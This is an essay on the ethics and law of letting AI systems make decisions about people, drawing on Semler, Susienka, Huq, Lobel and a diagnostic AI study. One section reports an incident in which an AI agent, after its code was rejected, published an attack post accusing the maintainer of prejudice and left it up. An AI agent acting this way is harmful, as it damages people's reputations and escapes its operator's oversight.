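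But the hospital probably still has to pay. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce also considered "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. An organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm the organisation had to prevent, even if the organisation was not negligent in using the system. The patient's complaint is then about the incorrect dose, which is where Semler says the wrong should be.

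These are legal duties about safety, and a court can order compensation without deciding that anyone behaved badly. But moral duties can work similarly. Slavny notes that breaking a promise may wrong someone even when the promisor is not at fault. If a man promises to water his neighbour's plants and relies on an automatic sprinkler that fails, he has broken his promise, and she can complain. Similarly, if the company owes Fabiana a fair decision, it can breach that duty through its software. Her right is therefore more useful than Semler suggests. She can no longer complain that the assistant manager judged her unfairly, but she can still demand an explanation, an apology and compensation from the company.

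This answer depends on someone owing the duty. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales warned of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm done by an AI system (PPC Land, *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). In England, strict liability for defective products, which does not require fault, usually covers software only when it is part of a physical product. Someone harmed by a carefully run online service with which they have no contract might, like Marcel with the wind, have no legal claim against anyone.

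### Known error rates

Now suppose Camilla knows that the AI system picks the wrong employee one time in ten. If she uses it for fifty dismissals, she can expect about five mistakes, though she does not know whom they will affect. She could say that the system made the mistakes and that she never chose to dismiss the wrong person.

Camilla does not know who will suffer, but that seems no better a defence for her than for the man who drops bricks from a bridge. It also does not help that she does not intend the mistakes. Eggert describes a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die. The pilot does not intend their deaths, but she has still killed them.

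If the assistant manager is also wrong one time in ten, Camilla can expect as many mistakes from him as from the AI system, but he makes them himself by judging the files badly. If Semler is right that the AI system does not act, no other agent comes between Camilla's choice and its effects. That premise therefore makes the system's mistakes easier to attribute to Camilla than the assistant manager's.

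But causing a foreseeable harm is not always a wrong. A health service that offers a vaccine may know that one patient in a million will have a severe reaction. If the vaccine saves many lives and patients know the risk, the service does not wrong the one who reacts badly. So if Camilla chose the most accurate method available and checked it properly, Fabiana may have been harmed without being wronged. She might still deserve compensation, which does not depend on fault.

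The question is then which error rates are acceptable and who answers for exceeding them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of autonomous weapons against Sparrow's argument about responsibility. They use the idea of a "tolerance level" for engineered systems to explain who is to blame when one malfunctions. If an army accepts one misidentified target in a thousand, a manufacturer is at fault for delivering a weapon that misidentifies ten in a thousand. An officer is at fault if she uses a sound weapon in fog that the tests did not cover. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, similarly argues that it is a mistake to assess these weapons by the system's reliability alone.

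Mistakes within the tolerance level are harder cases, because everyone may have followed the rules. But somebody set the level, as Elena's bank set its cut-off score. If Camilla's company accepted one wrongful dismissal in ten to save a manager a few hours, Fabiana could reasonably complain that it had valued her job too little.

### An apology from an AI agent

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting library, rejected code from an AI agent. Willison (2026) reported that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh describes what followed in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent posted an apology but left the attack online. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The agent's instructions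 included "Don't stand down" and described it as a programming god. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had acted without the operator's direction.

If it did, then on Semler's view the apology was mere behaviour, just as the attack was, and could not give Shambaugh what a wrongdoer's apology gives. But Shambaugh can still blame the operator, who let an agent with combative instructions publish posts that nobody checked, for the damage to his reputation as well as for the poor supervision. He does not know who the operator is, but he would have the same difficulty if a person had written the attack anonymously.

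### Low stakes and consent

Semler's exception for AI calendars follows from this argument, because losing a possible complaint matters little when the person affected has little at stake.

The person affected can also give up the claim to a human decision. Fabiana might prefer the AI system, perhaps because she thinks the assistant manager dislikes her. Or she might care only about being compensated if the decision is wrong. Semler insists that the choice belongs to Fabiana and that Camilla cannot make it for her.

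This is difficult to arrange in Camilla's case because the decision also affects Fabiana's colleague. If Fabiana wants the AI system to decide and the colleague wants a person, Camilla cannot satisfy both. She could use the system only if both agreed freely, before anyone knew the result. An employee who accepts AI decisions in the small print of her contract because every employer in town demands it has given up little by choice.

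People whom autonomous weapons may kill can hardly consent to how that decision is made, since armies do not ask them. Because their lives are at stake, Semler concludes that a ban on letting such weapons make these decisions would be reasonable.

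## Recognition respect and the right to a human decision

Semler focuses on what people can demand when a decision about them goes wrong, while Susienka argues that they can lose something even when the decision is right.

Take a defendant called Owen, who is 24 and has pleaded guilty to burgling a house. The court's AI system weighs his record, the value of what he stole and the fact that he looks after a young daughter, and sentences him to three years in prison. An experienced judge would have given him the same sentence for the same reasons. On Susienka's view, Owen has still missed out on something he had a claim to. Her argument goes roughly like this:

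1. Every person has a claim to recognition respect.
2. When a decision will change the course of someone's life, this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of it.
3. Only a moral agent who grasps what the decision means for that person can do this.
4. AI systems are not agents of this kind.
5. So a person whose life an AI system changes in this way does not get the respect they have a claim to, even if the decision is right.

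In a 1977 article, the philosopher Stephen Darwall used the term "recognition respect" for the respect that people can claim simply as persons. He contrasted it with appraisal respect, the esteem people earn through their character or achievements. A judge may have no esteem for a burglar, but she must still take seriously that he is a person.

Someone bears the weight of Owen's sentence only if they endorse it as right for him, knowing what it will do to his life and his daughter's. Susienka thinks that people who make such choices usually feel burdened by them even when they choose correctly, and that we should worry about anyone who doesn't. A clerk who reads out the system's result doesn't bear the weight, because she hasn't made the judgement her own. Nobody bears it either if the court divides the task among so many staff that none of them feels responsible.

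Susienka accepts that AI systems are rudimentary agents because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she says they have no emotions or self-consciousness, and do not share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible. A judge could lose her liberty or be separated from her child, so she has some idea of what three years will be like for Owen. Susienka adds that even if an AI system could bear the weight of a decision, people would still have to ask whether to hand over duties they owe to one another.

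The second premise is the most doubtful. Susienka argues that a court that uses the same unbiased system for every defendant treats them all alike without anyone recognising them as equals. The system itself doesn't respect anyone, just as automatic doors open for every customer without respecting any of them. But a parliament might introduce the system out of respect for black defendants, because judges had been giving them longer sentences. Susienka therefore has to show that Owen also has a claim to respect from somebody who deals with his own case.

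### Duties that come with a role

She bases this claim on the duties that come with roles. Doctors have duties of care to their own patients, and judges have duties of justice and respect to the defendants before them. This makes her problem different from Matthias's responsibility gap, where it is unclear who should answer for a harm. In Owen's case everyone knows whose job it was to judge him, and that person did not do it. The judge is a little like a father who pays a stranger to go to his son's parents' evening when he should have gone himself, even if the stranger may ask better questions.

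Roles also limit the argument's scope. A bank does not owe Elena the kind of care a doctor owes a patient, so the argument may not cover her loan. Susienka wants the public to decide where the limits lie, but expects the protected decisions to concern liberty, health and relationships.

But roles change. Telephone operators used to connect calls by hand, and callers were not treated with less respect when machines took over. If parliament gave sentencing to an AI system, judges would no longer have a duty to sentence Owen, so Susienka needs to explain why parliament should not do this.

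Tasioulas asks how it would feel to live in a world where judgements about our moral standing came from machines that "do not have a share in human solidarity" and could not be held accountable as a human judge can. A human judge has to obey the same criminal law as the defendant and could one day be tried under it. This is part of the reciprocity among citizens that Tasioulas values in criminal justice. A machine would not be the defendant's fellow citizen in this sense, even if Parliament gave it a judge's work.

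Tasioulas also suggests that when several options are equally defensible, leaving the choice to people lets them express and develop their characters. This argument is more persuasive for choosing a career than for sentencing. Owen may not want a judge to express her character through the length of his prison term. Tasioulas accepts that such freedom can conflict with treating like cases alike.

Schmidt Sciences describes the "right to a human decision" as one of the new human rights that Tasioulas's project is developing. A white paper from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) argues for a qualified version, which would forbid AI systems to make certain decisions and could let people opt out of or appeal the decisions AI was allowed to make. A ban would guarantee Owen a human judge from the start, whereas an appeal would give him one only after the system had sentenced him, and only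 if he asked.

### The dignity of the judge

Susienka thinks that judges who hand over their decisions also degrade their own dignity. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), distinguish two kinds of dignity this claim could refer to. Intrinsic dignity is the worth that every human being has equally, and nothing can reduce it. Social dignity depends on a person's role and standing, and can rise or fall. In their example, a stranger spits near the feet of Cynthia, an appeal judge, without knowing who she is. He violates her social dignity as a member of the community, but not her dignity as a judge.

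Tamez and Symons argue that AI threatens the social dignity of judges, much of which comes from giving reasons for their decisions. A judge who relies on a system she cannot explain has a weaker claim to that dignity. They recommend systems whose results can be explained, training for judges, and using AI to support human judgement rather than replace it.

If nothing can reduce intrinsic dignity, a sentence imposed by an AI cannot reduce Owen's, but it might still fail to honour it. Tamez and Symons allow for this when they discuss robots that look after old people. Such robots arguably fail to honour old people's dignity even if they make their lives more comfortable. Susienka's argument about Owen requires only the weaker claim that the sentence fails to honour his dignity.

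The social dignity of judges is a poor reason to rank AI decisions lower. Tamez and Symons themselves say it might be good if some roles lost dignity, and Owen isn't responsible for protecting the prestige of the legal profession.

### Judges who show no respect

Suppose Owen gets a human judge who has forty cases that morning. She glances at his file, says "three years" and calls the next defendant. She is a moral agent, but she has not felt the seriousness of the decision. A judge who despises people from Owen's neighbourhood would give him even less recognition.

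Susienka can agree, because on her view recognition requires a moral agent but a moral agent does not guarantee it. But then a right to a human decision gives Owen only a chance of recognition, and in an overworked court that chance may be small. She could add that Owen can at least complain that the judge could have given him recognition and did not. That is true, but if the court had used an AI system, he could make a similar complaint about the officials who chose it.

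The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that people usually keep more of their dignity in front of a human official than in front of a machine. The official is a powerful stranger who discusses their faults in public and may dislike them. Huq thinks an impersonal machine might be easier on them. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that people claiming welfare benefits might feel the same.

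Woebot's users chose to talk to it, and it had no power over them, so we can learn little from their experience about being sentenced. Being spared embarrassment is also different from being respected. Surgeons who mock an unconscious patient disrespect him even if he never finds out. Still, Huq is right that defenders of human decisions cannot just assume that officials treat people with dignity.

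Susienka accepts that people who have suffered from a pattern of biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and she would not stop them from having one. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, for instance when the alternative is a long delay. So she gives human decisions weighted rather than absolute priority. But she sees the demand for AI decisions partly as a symptom of mistrust. In a 2021 poll, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, and she thinks societies should work on the causes of such results. This may be good advice for a society, but it does not help a defendant who will soon face a judge known for being hard on people like him.

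### When a judge adopts the AI system's sentence

Suppose an AI system only proposes a sentence, suggesting three years for Owen. The judge reads his file, thinks about his daughter, concludes that three years is right and tells him so in person. By Susienka's description, the judge has borne the weight of the decision. The system's role then seems as harmless as that of a legal assistant who drafts a judgment. If so, Susienka's argument rules out excluding people from the decision, but not letting an AI system work out the answer first.

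Mandatory sentences raise the harder question of whether a judge can give recognition to someone whose sentence she did not choose. In England a judge must sentence a murderer to life, whatever she thinks of the case, and decides only the minimum term. She can still speak to him as a person and face what the sentence will do to him. If this is enough for recognition, a court could let an AI system set Owen's term as long as a judge heard him and explained it. If it is not enough, mandatory sentences already deny people recognition, even when no AI is involved. Susienka seems committed to the second view, because she says merely reporting a system's output falls short of taking moral responsibility.

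She also expects that people who can override an AI system's proposals will rarely do so, because psychological pressure and the wish for efficiency push them to agree. Judges like the one who thinks carefully about Owen's daughter may therefore be uncommon. This is a good reason to doubt that a signature shows real endorsement, though it does not count against the judges who do endorse what they sign.

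### Individual and statistical judgement

Susienka also objects to how AI systems reach their conclusions. A system might judge her by her postcode or her parents' behaviour. She argues that she deserves "a judgment about my case" rather than a report about people who resemble her in a few respects. She adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability.

Evidence about other people can be a good reason for a decision about one person. If nine out of ten people with a certain test result have a disease, a patient with that result has good reason to see a doctor. Human experts also generalise from other people's cases. A judge who expects a young burglar to reoffend because others with his record usually do is relying on fewer cases than an AI system would, and on memory.

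Huq similarly argues that an AI system can use detailed evidence about one person, while a human can rely on a stereotype. Governments already use population-wide figures to justify seat belt laws, and he sees no obvious objection to using such figures for predictions about bail or parole.

He does see a difference when a decision is about what someone did in the past. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out, but believes the screen is blue because it usually is. His friend walks past, and the screen looks blue to her. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was just unlucky, because his belief did not depend on its actual colour. His friend's belief did, so she may need her eyes tested.

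Suppose Owen had denied the burglary, and the only evidence was that nine out of ten men found near burgled houses with a crowbar, as Owen was, are burglars. A court that convicted him on this basis would be in the laptop owner's position, since it would have done so whether or not he was guilty. Huq says that such convictions do not deter crime, because staying innocent would not protect anyone from them. He concludes that deterrence is the state's interest, and so cannot give Owen a right.

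This argument seems too quick. An innocent man has a strong interest in a verdict that depends on what he did. But he could make the same complaint about a human jury that relied on the crowbar statistic. An AI system that examined video of the burglary would be more like the friend who saw the screen. The complaint is about the kind of evidence, so it does not give Owen a right to a human decision.

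Sentencing also involves deciding what someone deserves. If Owen gets an extra year because people from his postcode often reoffend, he is arguably being punished for what other people did. Susienka's complaint is most convincing here, but it would be just as convincing if a human judge had added the year.

### Huq's four possible grounds

Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but Huq argues against such a right. His article is about governments that use machine learning to give people benefits or impose burdens on them. He is wary of appeals to dignity that no fuller theory supports, and cites a survey which found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five senses. He considers four possible justifications for the right.

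Huq says that machines will often make fewer mistakes overall than humans on tasks that both can do. He is seriously concerned about mistakes that fall more heavily on one race, but treats this as a separate problem of equality. Going back to human officials would not solve it, because their mistakes can follow the same pattern and there may be more of them.

Huq doubts that people's wish to take part in a decision, even when doing so makes no difference to the result, supports a right to a human decision. Most criminal defendants take part through a lawyer, and those who represent themselves have to follow formal rules that they may barely understand. Many defendants understand the workings of a court no better than those of an algorithm. He suspects that the wish to deal with a person may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" and that the next generation may not share it. The hope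 that a human will show mercy doesn't establish a right to a human decision either, because nobody has a right to mercy.

The need to correct mistakes is harder to dismiss. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who tells the story, sees it as an argument for human review.

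Huq replies that reviewers also introduce mistakes. In studies of probation officers, overriding a risk assessment tool made predictions less accurate. Reviewers also can't easily tell honest appeals from dishonest ones. People with money or education may be more likely to appeal, and an undeserving applicant who wins may take a benefit that somebody else needed. Where the law lists exactly which facts count, telling an official about other facts achieves nothing.

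His main example is sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he describes as a very simple algorithm. One later study found that differences between judges' sentences had doubled, so a defendant could get six months more just by being assigned to a harsh judge. Some studies also found larger racial disparities.

This is strong evidence against giving judges more discretion, but weaker evidence against having human judges. Under the old rules, a judge still sat in front of each defendant and passed sentence. If Owen mainly needs someone to hear him and take responsibility for his sentence, he might get that under strict guidelines, along with more equal treatment.

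One version of this ground is that the state should treat people as individuals, which Huq rejects for the reasons already given about statistics. Another is that the state owes people reasons. Huq replies that officials often give none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that AI decisions have more reasoning behind them than it seems, because a system's designers have reasons for choosing its data and goals. But Owen could know why the designers chose burglary records as training data and still not know why he got three years instead of two.

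Requiring human decisions might have useful side effects. It might slow the state down, which could be good when the state uses lethal drones. It might also stop officials from trusting machines too much, limit the power of large organisations, or allow the law to keep developing. Huq takes these benefits seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor way to secure them, because its effects depend on who happens to use it. Regular audits would be a better check on excessive trust, for instance, and breaking up concentrations of power would be a more direct remedy.

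### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the usual standards of its industry. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work.

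Under this right, the remedy for a mistake would usually be to repair the system. If a background check confuses people with similar names, fixing it helps everyone with a common name, including those who would never have appealed. Huq says that the mistake alone does not prove that anyone wronged Taylor, because that depends on whether the system that classified her was flawed.

That is a sensible way to improve a housing agency, but Taylor also needs housing while the engineers work on the software. The two rights are compatible, because an agency could audit its system and also have a person review cases like hers. Huq's evidence about bad reviewers is a reason to design those reviews carefully.

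Huq also thinks machines should never make certain decisions. In some, there is nothing suitable to measure and predict, as critics say of teachers' contributions to their pupils' progress. Others involve ethical judgement, which he did not expect machines to exercise effectively in the foreseeable future. He says this rules machines out of much of what courts do. So he and Susienka might treat Owen's case in nearly the same way, with a system estimating how likely Owen is to reoffend and a person deciding what he deserves.

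Huq's reason for involving a person depends on what machines can do, and models now write moral justifications that people can rate as highly as an ethicist's. If AI systems become good enough at moral reasoning, Huq's reason will no longer hold. Susienka's still would, because it doesn't depend on the machine getting the answer wrong.

### Which of Susienka's claims survive

Huq's critique refutes Susienka's general complaint about statistics, because people generalise too and predictions based on large numbers of cases can be fair. She also cannot assume that a defendant will feel more respected by a judge than by a machine.

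Susienka's claim about roles holds up better, because Huq looks for an individual right against the state and mostly considers how human decisions would affect results, incentives or people's feelings. He does not ask whether judges have a duty to face the people they send to prison. They could have this duty even if carrying it out made no sentence more accurate and left defendants feeling no better. Susienka also admits that other considerations can outweigh recognition, so evidence that machines make fewer mistakes does not refute her. It only shows how many more mistakes we may have to accept for the sake of recognition.

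In a footnote, Huq also says he is not sure he has a complete response to an argument by the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, though he does not find it compelling. Allan argues that people who take part in legal proceedings about themselves exercise moral responsibility as equal citizens, and that the law's claim to their allegiance rests on this. This idea is close to Tasioulas's reciprocity, and it fits Owen's case well. Many philosophers think that punishment expresses a community's condemnation. Owen belongs to that community, so it makes sense for him to want one of its members to condemn him, listen to his answer and stand by the sentence.

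It makes much less sense to want this for a parking fine, so the remaining argument applies to only a small part of what AI systems decide. Even there, it gives a stronger reason for a person to hear Owen and answer for his sentence than for a person to calculate it.

### What senior judges have said

In 2024 Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls leads the civil justice system of England and Wales, proposed a fundamental right to human oversight of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence, though he conceded that such decisions would be difficult to define, the Law Gazette reported. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) asked whether offenders should be able to choose whether a human or a machine sentences them. He noted that Chinese judges already use AI in sentencing.

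He gave three reasons to hesitate before letting machines make judicial decisions. The courts are a last resort, so after an appeal there is usually no way to correct a mistake. Machines may never fully imitate human emotion, idiosyncrasy, empathy and insight. They might also stop the law from developing, especially if people become unable to check the machines' decisions.

Only the point about empathy is close to Susienka's argument. The worry about uncorrected mistakes also applies to human judges, and freezing the law is one of the side effects Huq considers. It is also odd to count idiosyncrasy in favour of human judges, since an American defendant's sentence could be six months longer depending on which judge is assigned.

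In February 2026, Vos said at the Old Bailey that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives" (New Law Journal, *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age*, 2026). He does not want to keep machines out of the courts, however. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech given in Edinburgh that April, Vos (2026) predicted that economics would lead machines to inform or direct routine decisions, and that dedicated programs would decide many such cases as reliably as judges do. He also gave several reasons why humans will remain important to justice: people will still need human judges for final appeals about their basic rights; justice depends on people's confidence in the system as much as on exact outcomes; and people need time, and often another person's help, to accept a decision that a machine made in seconds.

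Dame Victoria Sharp, another of the country's most senior judges, is more worried about how AI may influence judges who remain formally in charge. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* (2026) reports a lecture in which she described a drift from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised risk scores and "eventually standardised dispositions". A judge might then believe she had considered Owen as an individual when a summary had already determined which facts about him she would notice.

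Vos shares some of this concern. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a speech given in Sydney in August, Vos (2026) said that a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to check would inevitably end up approving them. He also described Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, as more cautious about AI than himself, citing Bell's concerns about bias, invented material and systems whose workings users do not understand.

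In Sydney, Vos argued that courts should not impose machine-made decisions on people without their fully informed consent. This would allow for Susienka's concession, because a defendant with reason to distrust judges could choose the machine. But a long wait for a judge can make that consent less free than it looks. Vos has said that an AI system could assess damages for an injury in a couple of minutes, while a person might wait two years for a hearing. If Owen had to wait in prison for a human judge but could have the machine's sentence today, he might choose the machine even if he badly wanted someone to hear him. To give him a real choice, the court would first have to shorten the wait for a judge.

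## Accuracy and the cost of preferring humans

Owen may want a judge to hear him before he goes to prison, but Nadia, who has had a fever for three weeks, mostly wants a correct diagnosis. If her doctor misses the cause and an AI system would have found it, she stays ill, and it would be little comfort to her that a moral agent made the mistake.

The strongest case against ranking AI decisions lower starts from people in her position:

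1. When a decision is wrong, the people it affects bear most of the cost.
2. If a more accurate decider is available, some of those errors are avoidable.
3. Nobody should have to bear an avoidable error unless something important enough justifies it.
4. The value of having a human decide is rarely important enough.
5. So the more accurate decider should usually decide, whether it is a person or a machine.

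This argument is compatible with human decisions having final value. Someone could agree with Semler that only the doctor performs a moral action and still think that Nadia's health should not suffer for it. The fourth step is the most disputed. It is easiest to accept when the value of a human decision goes to somebody else, for instance if a hospital avoided the AI system to protect its doctors' standing. It is harder to accept in Owen's case, because he would receive the recognition himself.

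### A duty to automate

In *Automation Rights*, the legal scholar Orly Lobel (2024) proposes turning this argument into law. People would have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, and institutions would have a duty to use it there. Sometimes the law would forbid people to intervene. Lobel's proposal could force an agency to use a machine, whereas Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision sets a standard for the machines an agency uses.

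Lobel observes that laws tend to insist on a human more firmly as the stakes rise. She thinks they should do the opposite, because that is when mistakes do the most harm. Aviation rules already favor automation when the stakes are high, allowing aircraft to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot. In 2023 the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks. Lobel supports the veto because a driver who can override the truck might make it less safe.

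Lobel blames a double standard in which people look at how often AI systems fail without asking how often humans fail at the same task. People also prefer existing arrangements and overrate their own performance. She would compare humans and machines on six points: current performance, how many people each can serve, how well each can explain its decisions, how easily others can trace its failures, how much it is likely to improve, and who is liable.

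Some of these six points could favour humans. If nobody can tell Elena why the bank's system refused her loan, the system does badly on explanation. But none of the six covers recognition, or Fabiana's interest in having her case decided by someone who could wrong her. Lobel's proposal therefore assumes that these matter little, and the biases she describes do not show that Susienka and Semler are wrong about them.

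Lobel does not always make the comparison she recommends. She cites a US government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but this figure does not measure how many crashes self-driving cars would cause through their own errors. A comparison would require crash rates for human drivers and self-driving cars on similar roads.

She also mentions experiments in which patients accepted worse care to have a human decide, and treats this as irrational. But if Nadia knows the odds and still wants a doctor, she is the one who risks worse care. A right to demand AI is therefore easier to defend than a duty to use it on people who would refuse it.

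### Seven reasons to automate

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer is more cautious in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2024). He gives seven reasons for letting AI systems make some decisions with a moral component, but does not claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. He also considers whether human review could limit those risks.

| Reason | Example | Can people review the decisions? |
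|---|---|---|
| Speed | A self-driving car must brake or swerve when a crash happens in front of it | No, there is no time |
| Scale | A website decides which of millions of users should see a sensitive advert | Yes, by checking a sample |
| Complex optimisation | A kidney exchange matches donors with patients | Yes, by comparing the result with a human's |
| Better models of the world | A system proposes a treatment for a patient | Not well, if they cannot understand its reasons |
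| Transparent process | A system allocates scarce medical resources | Yes, but overruling it makes the process less transparent |
| Poor human judgement | A program holds back an email written after a night's drinking | Sometimes, if another person is available |
| Cost | A government health hotline decides which callers reach a human | Yes, by checking a sample |

In some of these cases, there is no good human decision to prefer. A passenger who has not been watching the road cannot take over in the second before a crash. In a kidney exchange, finding the matching that allows the most transplants is a hard computational problem, and someone also has to decide whether a patient's age or dependants should count. A committee could choose from a shortlist, but there may be far too many possible matchings for people to look through, so software would have to draw up the shortlist. The software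 would need to make moral judgements to include the best option. People who rank AI decisions lower can still accept automation in these cases, because a less valuable decision may be better than none.

If outcomes are all that matter, even a less accurate AI system can be the better choice. Conitzer supposes that callers to the hotline would be better off talking to a trained person. But the government could spend the money it saves by using AI on preventive health education, which might help more people than the worse hotline harms.

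### Judges who disagree

Human judges also differ from one another, as the six-month differences between American judges' sentences show. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that algorithms can eliminate this "noise", which he defines as "unwanted variability in judgments".

Noise can reveal errors even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two judges separately decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases, each of which has a correct answer, and disagree about 20 of them. One judge must be wrong in each of those 20 cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It is higher if they are both wrong in any of the cases where they agree.

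If the courts used one stable AI system for every case, an offender's sentence would no longer depend on which judge was available. But consistent sentences can still be wrong, as they often would be if a court gave every burglar ten years. A language model may also give different answers to the same file submitted twice. The argument from noise therefore supports AI decisions only if the system is accurate as well as consistent, and does better than judges who follow strict guidelines.

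### The trade-off

Error rates give another way to write the rule for weighted priority. Let *e*<sub>H</sub> and *e*<sub>A</sub> be the error rates of the human and the AI system, and *c* the moral cost of one error. Let *h* now stand for the value that having a human decide adds to a decision. The expected cost of using the AI system is *c* × *e*<sub>A</sub>. The expected cost of using the human is *c* × *e*<sub>H</sub>, less the added value *h*. The human should decide only if

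*h* > *c*(*e*<sub>H</sub> − *e*<sub>A</sub>).

If the human makes fewer errors, the right-hand side is negative, and the human should decide even if *h* is zero. If the AI system makes fewer errors, the human should decide only if *h*/*c* is greater than the difference between the error rates.

The gap in accuracy between an AI system and a human is at most 1. So anyone who thinks that a human decision adds more value than an error removes will always choose the human, even if the human is always wrong and the AI system always right. In practice this gives human decisions absolute priority, though people who hold this view may describe the priority as weighted.

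### Diagnosing simulated patients

In some tasks, AI is already much more accurate than humans. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

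Most medical AI systems examine all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO has to gather the information itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. A physician or an AI system reads a few sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

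A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If asked for a test that is not in the file, it makes up a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test does not help with the diagnosis. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and marks it correct if any difference would hardly change the patient's treatment.

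MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the cost and check the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A model without the panel treated the antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel started with a question about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

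A model might do well only because the published cases were in its training data. Nori and colleagues therefore set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on these as on the others.

The simulation still leaves out a lot. The physicians were generalists working alone, who would normally send such patients to specialists. In the 2025 version, the 21 physicians could not look anything up. They were right 20% of the time on average, and the best of them was right 41% of the time. Every patient in the journal's cases turned out to be ill, so those cases cannot be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The Gatekeeper answers in clinical language, whereas Nadia might be frightened or forget to mention a trip abroad. The scores also don't account for the pain and risk of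 tests, or measure whether patients would recover.

Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same hospital have already tested an OpenAI model in several experiments, some using emergency patients' records. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suspected that lupus explained a patient's condition.

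HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study with less favourable results. Models were highly accurate about the final diagnosis but worse at listing the illnesses a patient might have, which is a serious weakness early in an illness, when a doctor has to decide what to rule out.

### What each priority implies

With references, the physicians misdiagnosed 64% of the hard cases and the system misdiagnosed 17%. If those rates carried over to real patients, choosing the physicians would mean 47 more wrong diagnoses in every 100 cases.

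Under tie-breaking priority, the system should make the diagnosis, because the two are nowhere near equal.

Under weighted priority, the physicians should decide only if *h* is greater than 0.47*c*, which means that a human diagnosis would have to add nearly half as much value as a wrong diagnosis takes away. For the emergency cases, *h* would have to be greater than 0.33*c*. If only correct human decisions have the added value, the threshold is higher. The physicians were right in 36% of the hard cases, so 0.36*h* would have to be greater than 0.47*c*, and *h* would have to be more than about 1.3 times *c*. That would make being diagnosed by a human worth more to Nadia than being diagnosed correctly, which is hard to believe.

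Absolute priority means preferring the physicians however many errors they make. Griffin's weaker notion of discontinuity does not support preferring them here, because it requires a decider to be accurate enough first, and being right 36% of the time is surely not enough. If the physicians had scored 90% and the system 95%, discontinuity might support preferring the physicians.

Few people who defend human decisions would choose the physicians here. Tasioulas thinks the output may be nearly all that matters in a diagnosis. Susienka wants to protect decisions about health, but a doctor could explain the system's diagnosis to Nadia and help her choose a treatment. The study is therefore strong evidence against giving human decisions absolute priority, but much weaker evidence about sentencing, where *h* may be larger and errors are harder to count.

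### Comparing different kinds of decision

Solove and Matsumi use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines should decide because people decide so badly. They accept that people are often biased, slow and impulsive. But they argue that machines decide differently, so putting a machine in charge can change what is being decided.

One of their examples is college admissions. Looking only at grades and test scores might be the most consistent method, but a college may also want students with unusual experiences and a balanced class. If it adopts a system that handles numbers best, grades and scores may come to matter more without anyone deciding that they should. Similarly, a tool that predicts reoffending can lead a judge to give that risk more weight, even though the prediction doesn't show how much weight the risk deserves.

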